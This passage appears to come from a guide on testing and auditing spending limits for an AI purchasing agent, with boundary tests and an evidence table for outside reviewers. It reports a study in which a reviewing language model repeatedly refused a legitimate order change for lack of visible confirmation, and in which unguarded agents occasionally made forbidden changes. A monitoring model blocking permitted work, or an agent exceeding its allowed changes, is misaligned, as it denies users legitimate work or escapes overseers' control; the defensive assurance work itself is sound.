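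The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to revalidate their risk controls periodically. The purchasing company could submit a $500.01 order every month and after each change to the rules, the payment service or the agent's tools. If the order goes to a merchant account that the company owns, the company loses little money if the order goes through. The order should look like any other so that the service can't treat it differently.

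A tester can check the daily limit without using up the budget. On a day when the agent has already spent more than $1,500, the tester can submit an order for one cent more than the amount left. If the service declines it, the day's total stays the same.

A month without refusals may mean that nobody needed to exceed the limit or that the check had stopped working, and a test can show which. If the number of overrides rises, the finance manager should review the orders involved.

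The tester should also count false refusals, in which the check refuses an order that is within the limit. These point to a faulty check or bad data, while refusals of necessary orders above the limit suggest that the limit is too low.

In some conversations in Im's study, a language model reviewed each change before the agent could make it. It rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, mostly for lack of confirmation of the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a message, but the reviewing model received only the first 800 characters. There was also little for the safeguard to prevent, since agents in the retail conversations without any safeguards made a forbidden change in only 2 of 240 cases. Across the whole study, the safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, though anyone who counted only refusals might have thought the reviewing model was working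 well.

### Evidence for an outside reviewer

An assurance case, as the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) defines it in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, makes a claim about a system and supports it with arguments and evidence. The purchasing company might claim that its agent can't spend more than $2,500 in any 24 hours. A reviewer should ask for the evidence in this order:

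| Evidence | What it shows | Grade it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit record | The company has chosen a value and a scope | Stated |
| 2. The running configuration, compared with the record | The system contains the same value, which may still have no effect | Stated |
| 3. A drill in which spending passes the limit, with the time until someone responded | People learn of a breach | Monitored |
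| 4. An approved order for $500.00 and a declined one for $500.01, and the same pair at the daily limit, all confirmed by the merchant | The service stops a breach | Enforced on the tested route |
| 5. A list of all payment routes, with a test of each | The agent can't avoid the check by a listed route | Enforced on all listed routes |
| 6. Results of the parallel and fault tests | The largest overshoot, and what happens when the check fails | Enforced, with a known maximum |
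| 7. The formal analysis and the results of random trials | How far the result extends to untested orders | Enforced, with stronger evidence |
| 8. Tests since the last change, drift reports and monthly counts | The evidence still applies to the running system | Enforced at present |

The drill in item 3 should use a copy of the system with the block switched off, because a working block would prevent the breach that the alert is meant to report.

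If the company can't supply item 4, the reviewer should grade the limit as monitored at most, even if the formal analysis is excellent. The reviewer can't rely on a proof about the rules to limit the agent's spending until someone has shown that the rules can stop a payment.

The reviewer should also choose an amount and a route without telling the company in advance, and watch the test, because a company's own assessment may miss a lot. In August 2020, internal auditors at Citigroup rated only 66 percent of the controls they tested on several trading desks as effective, and management's assessment had included none of the problems they raised.
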